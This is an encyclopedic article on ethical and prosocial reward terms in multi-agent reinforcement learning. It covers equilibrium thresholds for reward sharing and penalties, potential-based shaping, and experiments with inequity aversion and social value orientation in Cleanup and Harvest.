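# Prosocial and ethical reward terms in multi-agent reinforcement learning

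## What is an ethical reward term, and why add one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. When several agents learn in the same environment, each from its own reward, they often harm one another or deplete a resource they all need. An ethical reward term (ethical term for short) is an extra number that a designer adds to an agent's reward to prevent this. It raises the reward when the agent helps others, or lowers it when the agent breaks a moral rule.

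### Learning while others learn

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. An episode is one run of the environment from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most studies discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

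The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a function that gives the probability of each next state after all agents act, and a separate reward function for each agent. A game with only one agent is a Markov decision process, where the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. With more agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. For that reason, as *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) explains, researchers usually look for an equilibrium instead. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. This makes the outcome stable but doesn't guarantee that it is good for any of the agents.

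The plainest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each one runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the rest as part of the scenery. Q-learning is a common choice. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after action a in state s, and corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The agent learns about the value of its conduct only through r. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents this way, using a neural network to represent each agent's estimates. They noted that, from the first agent's perspective, the environment keeps changing because the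 second agent is also learning.

### Why two self-interested learners defect

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row agent's reward, and the second is the column agent's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives the higher reward in both cases, and the same holds for the column agent, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Yet both agents would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

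Leibo and colleagues use a set of inequalities to define when a game of this form is a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must give a higher reward than mutual defection (3 against 1) and than being exploited (3 against 0). It must also give a higher reward than taking turns exploiting each other (twice 3 is more than 5 plus 0). Finally, players must have at least one of two motives to defect, and in the prisoner's dilemma they have both. Researchers call the motive greed when exploiting a cooperator gives a higher reward than cooperating with it, and fear when defecting against a defector gives a higher reward than cooperating with it.

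Two independent learners end up in mutual defection. Early in training, each acts more or less at random, so cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3. Both agents therefore shift towards defecting. As they do, the average reward for cooperating falls towards 0 and the average for defecting falls towards 1, so defecting looks like the better action throughout.

Repetition complicates this, because an agent that remembers the last round can punish defection. Suppose two agents cooperate until either one defects, and then defect in every later round. With the payoffs above, an agent that defects first gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so continued cooperation is an equilibrium whenever γ is at least 0.5. Self-interested learners still tend to miss this equilibrium. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes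 and Musolesi (2023) had pairs of Q-learners play 10,000 rounds with γ at 0.9 and slightly different payoffs (4, 3, 2 and 1), for which the threshold is also 0.5. Each agent could see both moves from the previous round. The agents that learned only from the game's payoffs settled on always defecting, and when two of them played each other, they never reached mutual cooperation.

Outside matrix games, agents have no single action labeled "defect". Leibo and colleagues show this with a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples worth 1 each on a small map. An agent can also fire a beam, and a rival hit twice is removed from the game for a while. After 40 million training steps, agents had learned to fire often in environments where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for a long time, and they fired much less where apples were plentiful. Firing itself earns no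 reward, so the aggression came entirely from competition over apples. When Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones, the table of returns had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

The problem in these examples is the reward. The algorithm works correctly, raising each agent's return as far as the other agent's behaviour allows. One solution is a single controller that chooses every agent's actions to maximise their total return. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents (three agents with six actions each have 216), and agents that run on separate machines or belong to separate owners may have no such controller. Another solution is to keep the agents separate and change what each one is rewarded for.

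### The combined reward

The usual form of the change is a sum:

combined reward = individual reward + ethical weight × ethical term

The individual reward is what the environment gives the agent for its own task, such as a reward for collecting an apple or 5 for exploiting a cooperator. The ethical term scores the same moment by an ethical standard, and is positive when it rewards the agent and negative when it penalizes it. The ethical weight is a fixed number that sets how much one unit of the ethical term is worth in units of individual reward. At weight zero, the agent is the self-interested learner described above. As the weight grows, the agent's own task matters less.

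Because a return is a sum of rewards, it splits in the same way. An agent trained on the combined reward maximises its individual return plus the weight times its ethical return, so the weight sets how much individual return the agent will give up for one unit of ethical return. Doubling every value of the ethical term and halving the weight leaves the combined reward unchanged, so a weight of 0.5 may describe very different agents in two studies that scale the ethical term differently. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue more generally in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that moral objectives typically share no common scale, so any reward that combines them depends on how the designer happened to scale each part.

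A positive weight also does not guarantee that agents will behave differently. If the ethical term is the other agent's reward and its weight is 0.1, cooperating with a cooperator yields 3.3, while defecting yields 5. Against a defector, cooperating yields 0.5 and defecting yields 1.1. Defecting yields more in both cases, so both agents keep defecting until the weight passes a threshold set by the payoffs.

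Not every study uses the sum. In Tennant and colleagues' experiments, the moral agents learn from a moral reward instead of the game's payoffs, which is closer to using a very large weight than a moderate one. Their "utilitarian" agent is an exception because its moral reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, which equals the combined reward with the other player's payoff as the ethical term and a weight of one. Ghasemi and Crowley describe another variant, in which the penalty applies to the policy as a whole. The designer specifies a template of virtuous behaviour, and training maximises expected reward minus a weight times the squared distance between the agent's action probabilities and the template's. This weight has the same role as the one in the sum.

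### Prosocial terms and rule-based terms

A salesperson whose bonus depends partly on her teammates' sales has a prosocial term in her pay. That part of the bonus is based on their results, regardless of what she did to help. A driver fined for running a red light faces a rule-based term. The fine is the same whether the crossing was empty or full of schoolchildren.

A prosocial reward term depends on other agents' rewards or on how rewards are distributed among the agents, while a rule-based term depends on what kind of act the agent performed. Tennant and colleagues built both kinds for the same games. Their utilitarian agent is prosocial, as is their "equality" agent, whose reward is highest when the two payoffs are equal. Their other two agents have rule-based terms that don't depend on payoffs. The "deontological" agent loses 5 points whenever it defects against a partner who cooperated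 in the previous round, and the "kindness" agent gains 5 points whenever it cooperates with anyone.

A prosocial term needs access to the other agents' rewards, which are readily available in a simulation but often not in the real world, while a rule-based term needs a test that recognises the forbidden act. This test is trivial in the prisoner's dilemma but harder in Gathering, where cooperativeness is a matter of degree. Leibo and colleagues had to measure how often a policy fires its beam and then choose cut-offs between peaceful and aggressive. A designer could penalise each shot, but an agent could still avoid the penalty by taking all the apples first without firing. A prosocial term, in turn, does not penalise an agent for breaking a promise or a rule if nobody's reward falls.

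### Where the idea comes from

Prosocial terms come mostly from work on game-playing agents, in which researchers borrowed the idea of social preferences from behavioural economics. Economists had long argued that people care about others' payoffs as well as their own. Tennant and colleagues list the main adaptations of this idea to reinforcement learning: the prosocial reward functions of Peysakhovich and Lerer, the aversion to unequal outcomes that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents, and the "social value orientation" of McKee and colleagues. Researchers in this area usually study whether agents with such preferences cooperate where selfish ones would not.

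Ethical reward terms also come from machine ethics, the study of how autonomous systems can behave ethically towards people and other machines. Part of that field treats ethics as one objective among several. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single reward with a list of rewards, one for each goal, and compares policies by the whole list. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the trade-off frontier, where an agent can gain individual return only by giving up ethical return. Multiplying each reward by a weight and adding the results turns the list back into one number, which with two goals is the combined reward above.

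Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, give the broadest view of this second literature. They searched seven databases, got 605 hits, and kept the relevant papers published before 4 January 2024. How many they kept is unclear, because their introduction says 62 and their account of the selection says 48. Changing the reward function was the most common technique by a wide margin, with 22 papers against 8 that changed the policy directly (a few did both). Among the papers that write ethics into the reward or the objective, they saw three patterns:

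- **Several objectives.** The ethical signal is a further reward beside the ordinary one for profit or efficiency.
- **Constraints.** Ethical behaviour earns nothing, but the agent must stay within limits, and in some of the papers it pays a penalty for crossing them.
- **Group benefit.** Ethical behaviour means conduct that maximises the benefit to a group of agents, typically in games about sharing a resource fairly.

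The combined reward covers the first pattern when the designer adds the objectives together, and the second when the limit is a penalty. It does not cover a strict constraint, which no amount of individual reward can override. The third pattern is where machine ethics overlaps with the work on social preferences. The two had seldom been combined. As late as 2023, Tennant and colleagues knew of no study in which agents with consequence-based and norm-based morals learned against each other.

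The review found that research teams rarely shared test environments and generally compared their ethical agents with agents that had no ethics at all, so the experiments are better evidence of whether a term has any effect than of which term works best. It also found that many papers left their ethical standard unstated. Ghasemi and Crowley object to the approach itself. They argue that combining several moral considerations into one number hides the trade-offs and encourages agents to exploit the number, while fixed rules break down in ambiguous or changing situations. Their paper is a critique and research agenda with no experiments, so these are reasons for suspicion that particular results may or may not confirm.

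### Seeds, runs and episodes

Training involves chance because agents try random actions to explore, neural networks start from random settings, and the environment itself may be random. A program gets this randomness from a pseudo-random number generator, and the random seed is the number that starts the generator. A training run is one complete training of the agents from one seed. An evaluation episode is one play-through by the agents after training has ended. A researcher can easily collect thousands of evaluation episodes from a single run, but they all describe the same trained agents.

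Evidence about a training method has to come from many runs, because the same method can produce different agents. Tennant and colleagues trained each pairing 100 times, with fresh seeds and starting states. Each training run, which they call an episode, lasted 10,000 rounds. In the Stag Hunt, a game where cooperation is the best reply to cooperation and defection to defection, two selfish learners ended in mutual defection in 36 of the 100 runs. The other 64 ended differently, although the algorithm and payoffs were the same. Training one pair and replaying it ten thousand times would have measured one outcome precisely without showing how often the others occur.

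## When does the added term change which behaviour pays?

An ethical term changes an agent's best choice only when it outweighs what the agent gains by defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator (greed, 5 instead of 3) and 1 by defecting against a defector (fear, 1 instead of 0). A term can outweigh only one of these gains, and the agents then face a new game that may have other problems.

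### Adding a share of the other agent's reward

Suppose each agent receives its own reward plus λ times the other agent's reward, where λ is the ethical weight. The payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 + 3λ, 3 + 3λ | 5λ, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 5λ | 1 + λ, 1 + λ |

Against a cooperator, cooperating yields a higher reward than defecting when 3 + 3λ exceeds 5, which requires λ above 2/3. Against a defector, it does so when 5λ exceeds 1 + λ, which requires λ above 1/4.

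When λ is below 1/4, defection still dominates, so it is the better choice whatever the other agent does, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Above 2/3, cooperation dominates and the dilemma disappears. Between the two thresholds, each agent prefers to do the opposite of the other. Game theorists call this game Chicken, and Tennant and colleagues use it under the name Volunteer's Dilemma. When λ is 0.5, for example, an agent facing a cooperator gets 5 by defecting and 4.5 by cooperating, while an agent facing a defector gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting.

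This middle range has two equilibria in which one agent cooperates and the other exploits it. The cooperator's individual reward is 0 and the exploiter's is 5. Together they earn more than the 2 they would get from mutual defection, but the cooperator earns less than it would have without any ethical term. Averaged over both agents, the cooperation rate in these equilibria is 50%, which a researcher could easily mistake for unfinished training. In a third equilibrium, both agents choose at random, and each cooperates with probability 2/3 when λ is 0.5.

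Each threshold is the agent's gain from defecting divided by the other agent's loss. Defecting on a cooperator gains the agent 2 and reduces the other's payoff by 3, so the threshold is 2/3. Defecting on a defector gains the agent 1 and reduces the other's payoff by 4, so the threshold is 1/4. Other payoffs can reverse which threshold is higher. If mutual cooperation gives each agent 4 instead of 3 and mutual defection gives each 2 instead of 1, the threshold is 1/4 against a cooperator and 2/3 against a defector. Between these thresholds, each agent prefers to do the same as the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

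The thresholds can also coincide. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that sign a contract to keep a share s of their reward and pass the rest to the others. With two agents, this has the same effect on their choices as a λ of (1 − s)/s. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, defecting always gains an agent 1 and lowers the other agent's reward by 3. Cooperation therefore dominates once agents keep less than 3/4 of their reward (λ above 1/3), and there is no middle range. The payoffs that Tennant and colleagues used also have a single threshold, at λ = 1/2, so their utilitarian agent, with its weight of one, was well above it.

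With more than two agents, the threshold depends on whether the designer sums or averages the others' rewards. When Willis and colleagues add a third agent and keep the total benefit of one agent's cooperation at 3, the share of reward that agents can keep falls from 3/4 to 3/5. The threshold for λ stays at 1/3 if the ethical term is the sum of the others' rewards, but doubles to 2/3 if the term is their average.

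Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Willis and colleagues require cooperation to dominate. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, require only that the outcome with the highest total reward be an equilibrium. They measure the smallest fraction of the total reward that must be added to each player's payoff to make it one. In the game with the reversed thresholds, a λ of 1/4 meets this weaker standard, but the stricter one needs a λ above 2/3. In their version of the tragedy of the commons, where users overexploit a shared resource, Apt and Schäfer find that no finite fraction is enough, so no λ below 1 meets even the weaker standard.

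### Penalising every defection

A rule-based term can charge an agent w each time it defects, whatever the other agent does:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − w |
| **Row defects** | 5 − w, 0 | 1 − w, 1 − w |

With a penalty of w for defecting, cooperating is the better reply to a defector when w is above 1, and the better reply to a cooperator when w is above 2. So the game remains a prisoner's dilemma while w is below 1 and becomes Chicken between 1 and 2, and cooperation is dominant above 2. A bonus of w for every act of cooperation has the same thresholds, because it only adds w to the agent's reward whichever action it takes, compared with the penalty. Tennant and colleagues' kindness agent receives such a bonus, but the bonus replaces the game's payoffs, so any positive amount makes cooperation dominant.

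Scaling the payoffs changes the thresholds for the penalty but not for the shared reward. If every payoff in the game is ten times larger, the thresholds for λ stay at 1/4 and 2/3 because they are ratios. The thresholds for w rise to 10 and 20, so a penalty that used to guarantee cooperation can have no effect.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, prove a similar result for MATE, a method in which agents send each other tokens of a fixed value. In a prisoner's dilemma, the token must be worth at least as much as the gain from defecting on a defector, and at least a third of the gain from defecting on a cooperator. A token that was large enough can therefore become too small when the payoffs are scaled up. They propose instead computing incentives from the differences between agents' rewards, so that the incentives grow and shrink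 with the payoffs.

### Penalising only betrayal

Many people would excuse an agent for defecting against a defector. A narrower rule charges w only for defecting on a cooperator:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − w |
| **Row defects** | 5 − w, 0 | 1, 1 |

Once w is above 2, the penalty removes the incentive to defect against a cooperator (greed), so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The incentive to defect against a defector (fear) remains, because defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0 whatever the value of w. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, and the game has become a Stag Hunt.

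An agent in this game should cooperate if it thinks the other agent will cooperate with a probability of at least 1/(w − 1), where w is the penalty. This threshold is 1/2 for a penalty of 3, 1/4 for a penalty of 5 and 1/10 for a penalty of 11. A heavier penalty lowers the threshold, but never to zero.

Tennant and colleagues' deontological agent applies this rule to its partner's previous move and learns only from the penalty. If the partner defected, the agent's immediate reward is zero whether it cooperates or defects, so fear of being exploited doesn't affect its choice.

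Prosocial terms can also leave fear in place. Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues gave their agents, subtracts α times the gap when an agent earns less than the other and β times the gap when it earns more. With the payoffs used here, β must exceed 0.4 to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. No α or β removes mutual defection as an equilibrium, because α makes being exploited even worse. Altmann and colleagues tested this term with α at 5 and β at 0.05 on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, and it did not produce cooperation. That failure is expected from the payoffs, at least for a single round, because betraying a cooperator still yielded −0.15, against −1 for cooperating. β would have had to exceed 1/3 to make cooperating the better reply. Their result is therefore weak evidence against inequity aversion with other coefficients.

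An added term can leave the dilemma unchanged, remove it, or turn it into a coordination problem, in which each agent's best choice depends on what the other will do. If the term is the other agent's reward or a penalty on every defection, a large enough weight removes the dilemma. If the penalty covers only betrayal, raising the weight is not enough, and something else must lead the agents to expect cooperation from each other.

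### Terms that cannot change the answer

Designers also add rewards simply to speed up learning, for instance by rewarding progress towards a distant goal. This is called reward shaping, and it carries a risk that the agent will pursue the added reward at the expense of the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced a form of shaping that avoids the risk. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′:

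F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the same discount factor that the agent uses for its return. Over an episode, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

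Suppose a designer uses potential-based shaping to discourage defection in a repeated game, giving a potential of −10 to every state in which the agent has just defected and 0 to the rest. With γ at 0.9, an agent that defects after cooperating immediately loses 9. On the next step it gets 10 back, whatever it does, which is worth exactly 9 after discounting. The agent therefore always recovers the penalty in full. An ordinary penalty of w is never returned, so it can make defection unprofitable.

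The result also holds for several agents. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, hold the other agents' policies fixed and apply the same cancellation to one agent's return. That agent's best replies don't change, so neither do the Nash equilibria, however many agents receive the shaping. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also prove the converse that for any shaping reward on state transitions that lacks this form, there is some game whose equilibria it may change.

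An ethical term meant to change the equilibria therefore cannot be potential-based, but a term that isn't potential-based may not change them either. For example, the term with λ = 0.1 is not potential-based, and both agents still defect in one round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Potential-based shaping can change which of the existing equilibria the agents find. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a game in which one agent first chooses between a safe route, which gives both agents 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, both get 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. The researchers trained pairs of Q-learners 100 times in each condition. Without shaping, the agents settled on matching actions 72% of the time. With a potential that favoured matching, they did so 100% of the time. With a potential that favoured mismatching, they never settled on matching, but they took the safe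 route instead of mismatching, because mismatching is not an equilibrium. Agents mismatched consistently only when they received a non-potential-based reward of 30 for reaching the mismatched state.

Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, applied potential-based shaping to repeated play. They took the potential from a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. Over 1,000 runs against an ordinary Q-learner, shaping raised the 25th percentile of the shaped agent's average reward from about 1.5 to 2.25, while the median hardly moved from 2.8 (full cooperation gives 3). Shaping therefore made cooperation easier to find with a partner that responds to defection. But against an opponent that always cooperated, the shaped agent learned to exploit it just as thoroughly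 as an unshaped one, earning close to the maximum of 4 per round.

One advantage of potentials for a designer of ethical terms is that they can stop an agent from earning a bonus repeatedly by undoing its own work. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for each piece of litter it picks up can gain reward by dropping litter and collecting it again. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. A potential that falls as litter accumulates would penalise the agent for dropping litter, which would cancel the gain from picking it up again. But the same cancellation also removes any lasting incentive the term gives the agent to clean up.

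### Repeated play and learning

The thresholds above apply to agents that play once, know the payoffs and choose an exact best reply. Willis and colleagues explain that repeating the game a known, finite number of times does not change the threshold at which cooperation becomes dominant. Agents play the last round like a single game because no rounds follow it. Their choices in the round before therefore cannot affect the last round, so they play that round like a single game too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

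When the game has no known last round, even a λ of 0.1 can matter. If both agents answer any defection with permanent defection, the lowest γ that sustains cooperation falls from 0.5 to about 0.44. The effect on Pavlov is larger. An agent that defects once against a Pavlov player gets 5 and then 1 before cooperation resumes, whereas continued cooperation would give it 3 in each of those rounds. With γ at 0.9 and no added term, defecting is worth 5.9 over the two rounds and cooperating is worth 5.7, so mutual Pavlov is not an equilibrium. With λ at 0.1, defecting is worth 5.99 and cooperating is worth 6.27, so mutual Pavlov becomes an equilibrium.

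A larger weight can undermine a punishment. Once λ passes 1/4, an agent facing a defector would rather cooperate, so the threat of permanent mutual defection is no longer credible, although other threats may be. Repetition also does not remove bad equilibria. Under the folk theorem, which Willis and colleagues cite, endless repetition creates infinitely many equilibria, and agents may prefer different ones.

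*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the reward-sharing analysis to larger environments, modelled as Markov games, which have no two-by-two payoff table to start from. In one example, agents choose how much to contribute, and there are again two thresholds for the share of their own rewards that they keep. Agents contribute partially between the thresholds and fully only below the lower one.

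Learning agents must also estimate the payoffs from experience while their partners change, so they may not cooperate even when the payoff table favours cooperation. Altmann and colleagues gradually changed the rewards during training and found that cooperation under MATE deteriorated in almost every setting. When the rewards grew, the fixed token may have become too small. But cooperation also fell when the rewards shrank towards zero, where a token of 1 was more than large enough by their formula, so the cause there must lie in the learning process or the token exchange. If the altered game has several equilibria, the starting point and early experience also help determine which one the agents reach.

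## How do agents behave when they are rewarded for others' outcomes?

A designer can calculate the thresholds for the prisoner's dilemma from the four payoffs in its table. Most experiments with prosocial terms instead use small video-game worlds, where an agent must learn by trial and error that its actions affect others, sometimes hundreds of steps later. Two of these worlds, Cleanup and Harvest, have become standard tests.

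### Cleanup and Harvest

The usual rules come from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). Five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps. Each sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself and earns a reward of 1 for every apple it collects. An agent can fire a fining beam, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the reward of the agent it hits by 50.

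In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but their growth depends on a distant river. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the water, at which point apples stop growing. The river starts at this level, so no agent earns anything until one leaves the field to clean. Cleaning earns no reward, and the apples it produces go to agents in the field.

Harvest requires agents to limit how many apples they take, rather than to do work. At each step, an empty spot regrows an apple with probability 5% if at least three apples remain within two squares, 2% if two remain, 0.5% if one remains, and 0% if none remain. A spot with three neighbouring apples therefore refills in about 20 steps on average, and a spot with one in about 200. An agent that takes the last apples in an area gains immediately, but the whole group gets no more apples from that area for the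 rest of the episode.

Researchers mostly score these games by collective return, the total reward of all agents, and by equality. Hughes and colleagues define equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2N × total return)

Here Rᵢ is agent i's return and N is the number of agents. For returns of 8, 2 and 2, the differences add up to 24 and the total is 12, so equality is 1 − 24/72, or 0.67. Some later papers use N − 1 instead of N, which gives 0.5 for the same returns, so equality scores from different papers are not always comparable.

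### A share of the partner's reward

The simplest prosocial term is the one the previous section analysed. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, write it as a weighted average:

combined reward = (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

With two agents, this leads to the same choices as an ethical weight of λ = α/(1 − α), so the "fully prosocial" agent, with α = 0.5, has λ = 1.

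Peysakhovich and Lerer studied Stag Hunts, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium but agents can fail to reach it because hunting alone is risky. Suppose that hunting together pays each agent 2, staying home pays 1 whatever the partner does, and hunting alone pays −2. A selfish agent should hunt only if it expects its partner to hunt with probability at least 0.75. If the agent weights its partner's payoff equally with its own (α = 0.5), the threshold falls to 0.375, because the loss it causes by staying home while its partner hunts now counts against it. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any two-player Stag Hunt, raising either agent's α widens the range of starting beliefs from which learning leads to mutual hunting.

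In their matrix experiments, one prosocial agent in a pair helped almost as much as two. With five agents, the results depended on who played with whom. Making only the central agent of a star-shaped network prosocial greatly raised the chance that the group would hunt, but one prosocial agent had little influence when everyone played with everyone. In a "weak-link" game, where the success of a shared project depends on whichever of the five agents works least, groups coordinated poorly over 100 training runs even when all five were prosocial. Working harder than the weakest member helps nobody, so caring about the others gives an agent no reason to increase its effort before they do.

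Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of agents on 5-by-5 grids. One of the games is called Harvest but differs from the other game of that name. Picking a ripe plant rewards both agents, while picking an unripe one rewards only the picker. Making one agent prosocial helped in this game, because even agents acting at random sometimes pick ripe plants, and both then experience the benefit. It helped little in a grid version of the Stag Hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent, which usually runs into it alone and learns to stay away. Peysakhovich and Lerer report average payoffs but no measure of equality. They warn that in a true social dilemma a partner may exploit a prosocial agent, and that others' rewards add noise to learning when the agent barely influences those rewards.

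### Inequity aversion

The previous section introduced inequity aversion for two agents. Hughes and colleagues took the term from an economic model by Fehr and Schmidt, and in larger groups it averages the gaps:

combined reward = own reward − α × (average shortfall) − β × (average lead)

An agent's shortfall against another agent is how much more the other has earned, or zero if the other has earned less. Its lead is how much less the other has earned, or zero if the other has earned more. Both are averaged over all the other agents. Hughes and colleagues informally compare the penalty for a shortfall to envy and the penalty for a lead to guilt. They got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05.

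Agents rarely collect apples at the same moment, so comparing their rewards step by step would constantly show inequality. The formula compares smoothed rewards instead. At each step, an agent's smoothed reward is a fixed fraction of its previous value plus the reward it just earned. If the fraction is 0.891, a value used in a later study, an apple counts half as much after six steps.

Smoothing also makes the weights much stronger in effect. The penalty for an apple recurs at every step until the apple fades from the smoothed reward, so the total is about nine times the initial penalty. An agent that stays ahead of everyone loses 0.05 immediately for each apple it takes and about 0.46 in total, nearly half the apple's value. An agent that stays behind loses about 11 for each apple that one of its four rivals takes, far more than the 1 it gives up to fine that rival.

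The guilt penalty worked best in Cleanup and the envy penalty in Harvest. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt penalty reached a high collective return, with two of them doing most of the cleaning. An agent that is ahead can shrink its lead by cleaning, since that grows apples for the others. The envy penalty did not help, because fining a rival does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, the guilt penalty brought only a small improvement, while the envy penalty brought a large one even when just one agent in five had it. That agent fined the others for over-harvesting until they stopped, though a huge amount of reward was lost to fines. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared, which supports their view that the penalties work by giving agents an early warning of long-term harm.

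The guilt penalty resolved the social dilemma in Cleanup only when all or most of the group had it, because agents without it could exploit the rest. Hughes and colleagues show their results, including equality in Cleanup, as learning curves and do not state the number of training runs. The curves clearly show the direction of the effects, but readers cannot tell how reliable those effects are.

### Social value orientation

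McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the others. They express the division as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

combined reward = own reward − w × |target angle − θ|

The angle θ is 0° if only the agent receives rewards, 45° if its reward equals the average of the others' rewards, and 90° if only the others receive rewards. The target angle is the agent's social value orientation, a term from social psychology, and w is the ethical weight. The rewards are again smoothed.

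McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate apple patches. In uniform populations every agent had the same target. In mixed populations the targets varied around a mean. There were 4 training runs for each uniform population and 16 for each mean in the mixed ones. The results, averaged over runs, were:

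| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

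Agents that aimed for an equal division did hardly better than selfish ones. In Cleanup, if nobody cleans, everyone gets zero reward, which is already equal, so these agents have little reason to change that. Altruistic populations collected far more, but a small minority of the agents received most of it. An altruist aims for the others to have all the reward, so when everyone is an altruist, nobody wants to collect the apples. Most agents settled into the prosocial work, and a few specialised in collecting.

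McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity solves this problem, and mixed populations did have significantly higher median returns in both games. But no uniform population had a target of 75°, so the best mixed population's advantage could come from its mean target rather than its diversity. Their regression within the mixed populations tests the effect of diversity more directly. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread of targets helped somewhat when the mean was high (p = 0.03). In Cleanup, where the mixed populations looked best, they found no such significant effect (p = 0.30), so the case for diversity itself is weak in that game.

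McKee and colleagues replayed one trained population per game for 100 episodes to compare agents with different targets. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more waste and left for the river while apples were still in sight. In HarvestPatch, they stayed further apart and more often left the last apple in a patch unpicked. These observations come from one training run per game.

Later work extends the finding that preferences shape behaviour. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) found in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that agents with different targets learn varied policies in dilemmas with other incentive structures too. According to *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026), changing which members of a network an agent cares about consistently shifts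 how agents gather resources in Harvest and Cleanup.

### Altruism and fairness in one formula

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine concern for others with concern for equality. The paper appeared online in July 2026, but it is in the format of a 2022 conference and its newest baseline is the inequity aversion of 2018, so it is not evidence about how the method compares with current ones. For two agents the formula is:

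utility = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight on the agent's own outcome is a, and ρ sets the concern for equality. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average and ignores inequality, although Wei and colleagues write that this happens at ρ = 0. As ρ falls, the lower of the two outcomes counts for more, and in the limit only the lower outcome counts. A separate part of the full formula handles negative outcomes.

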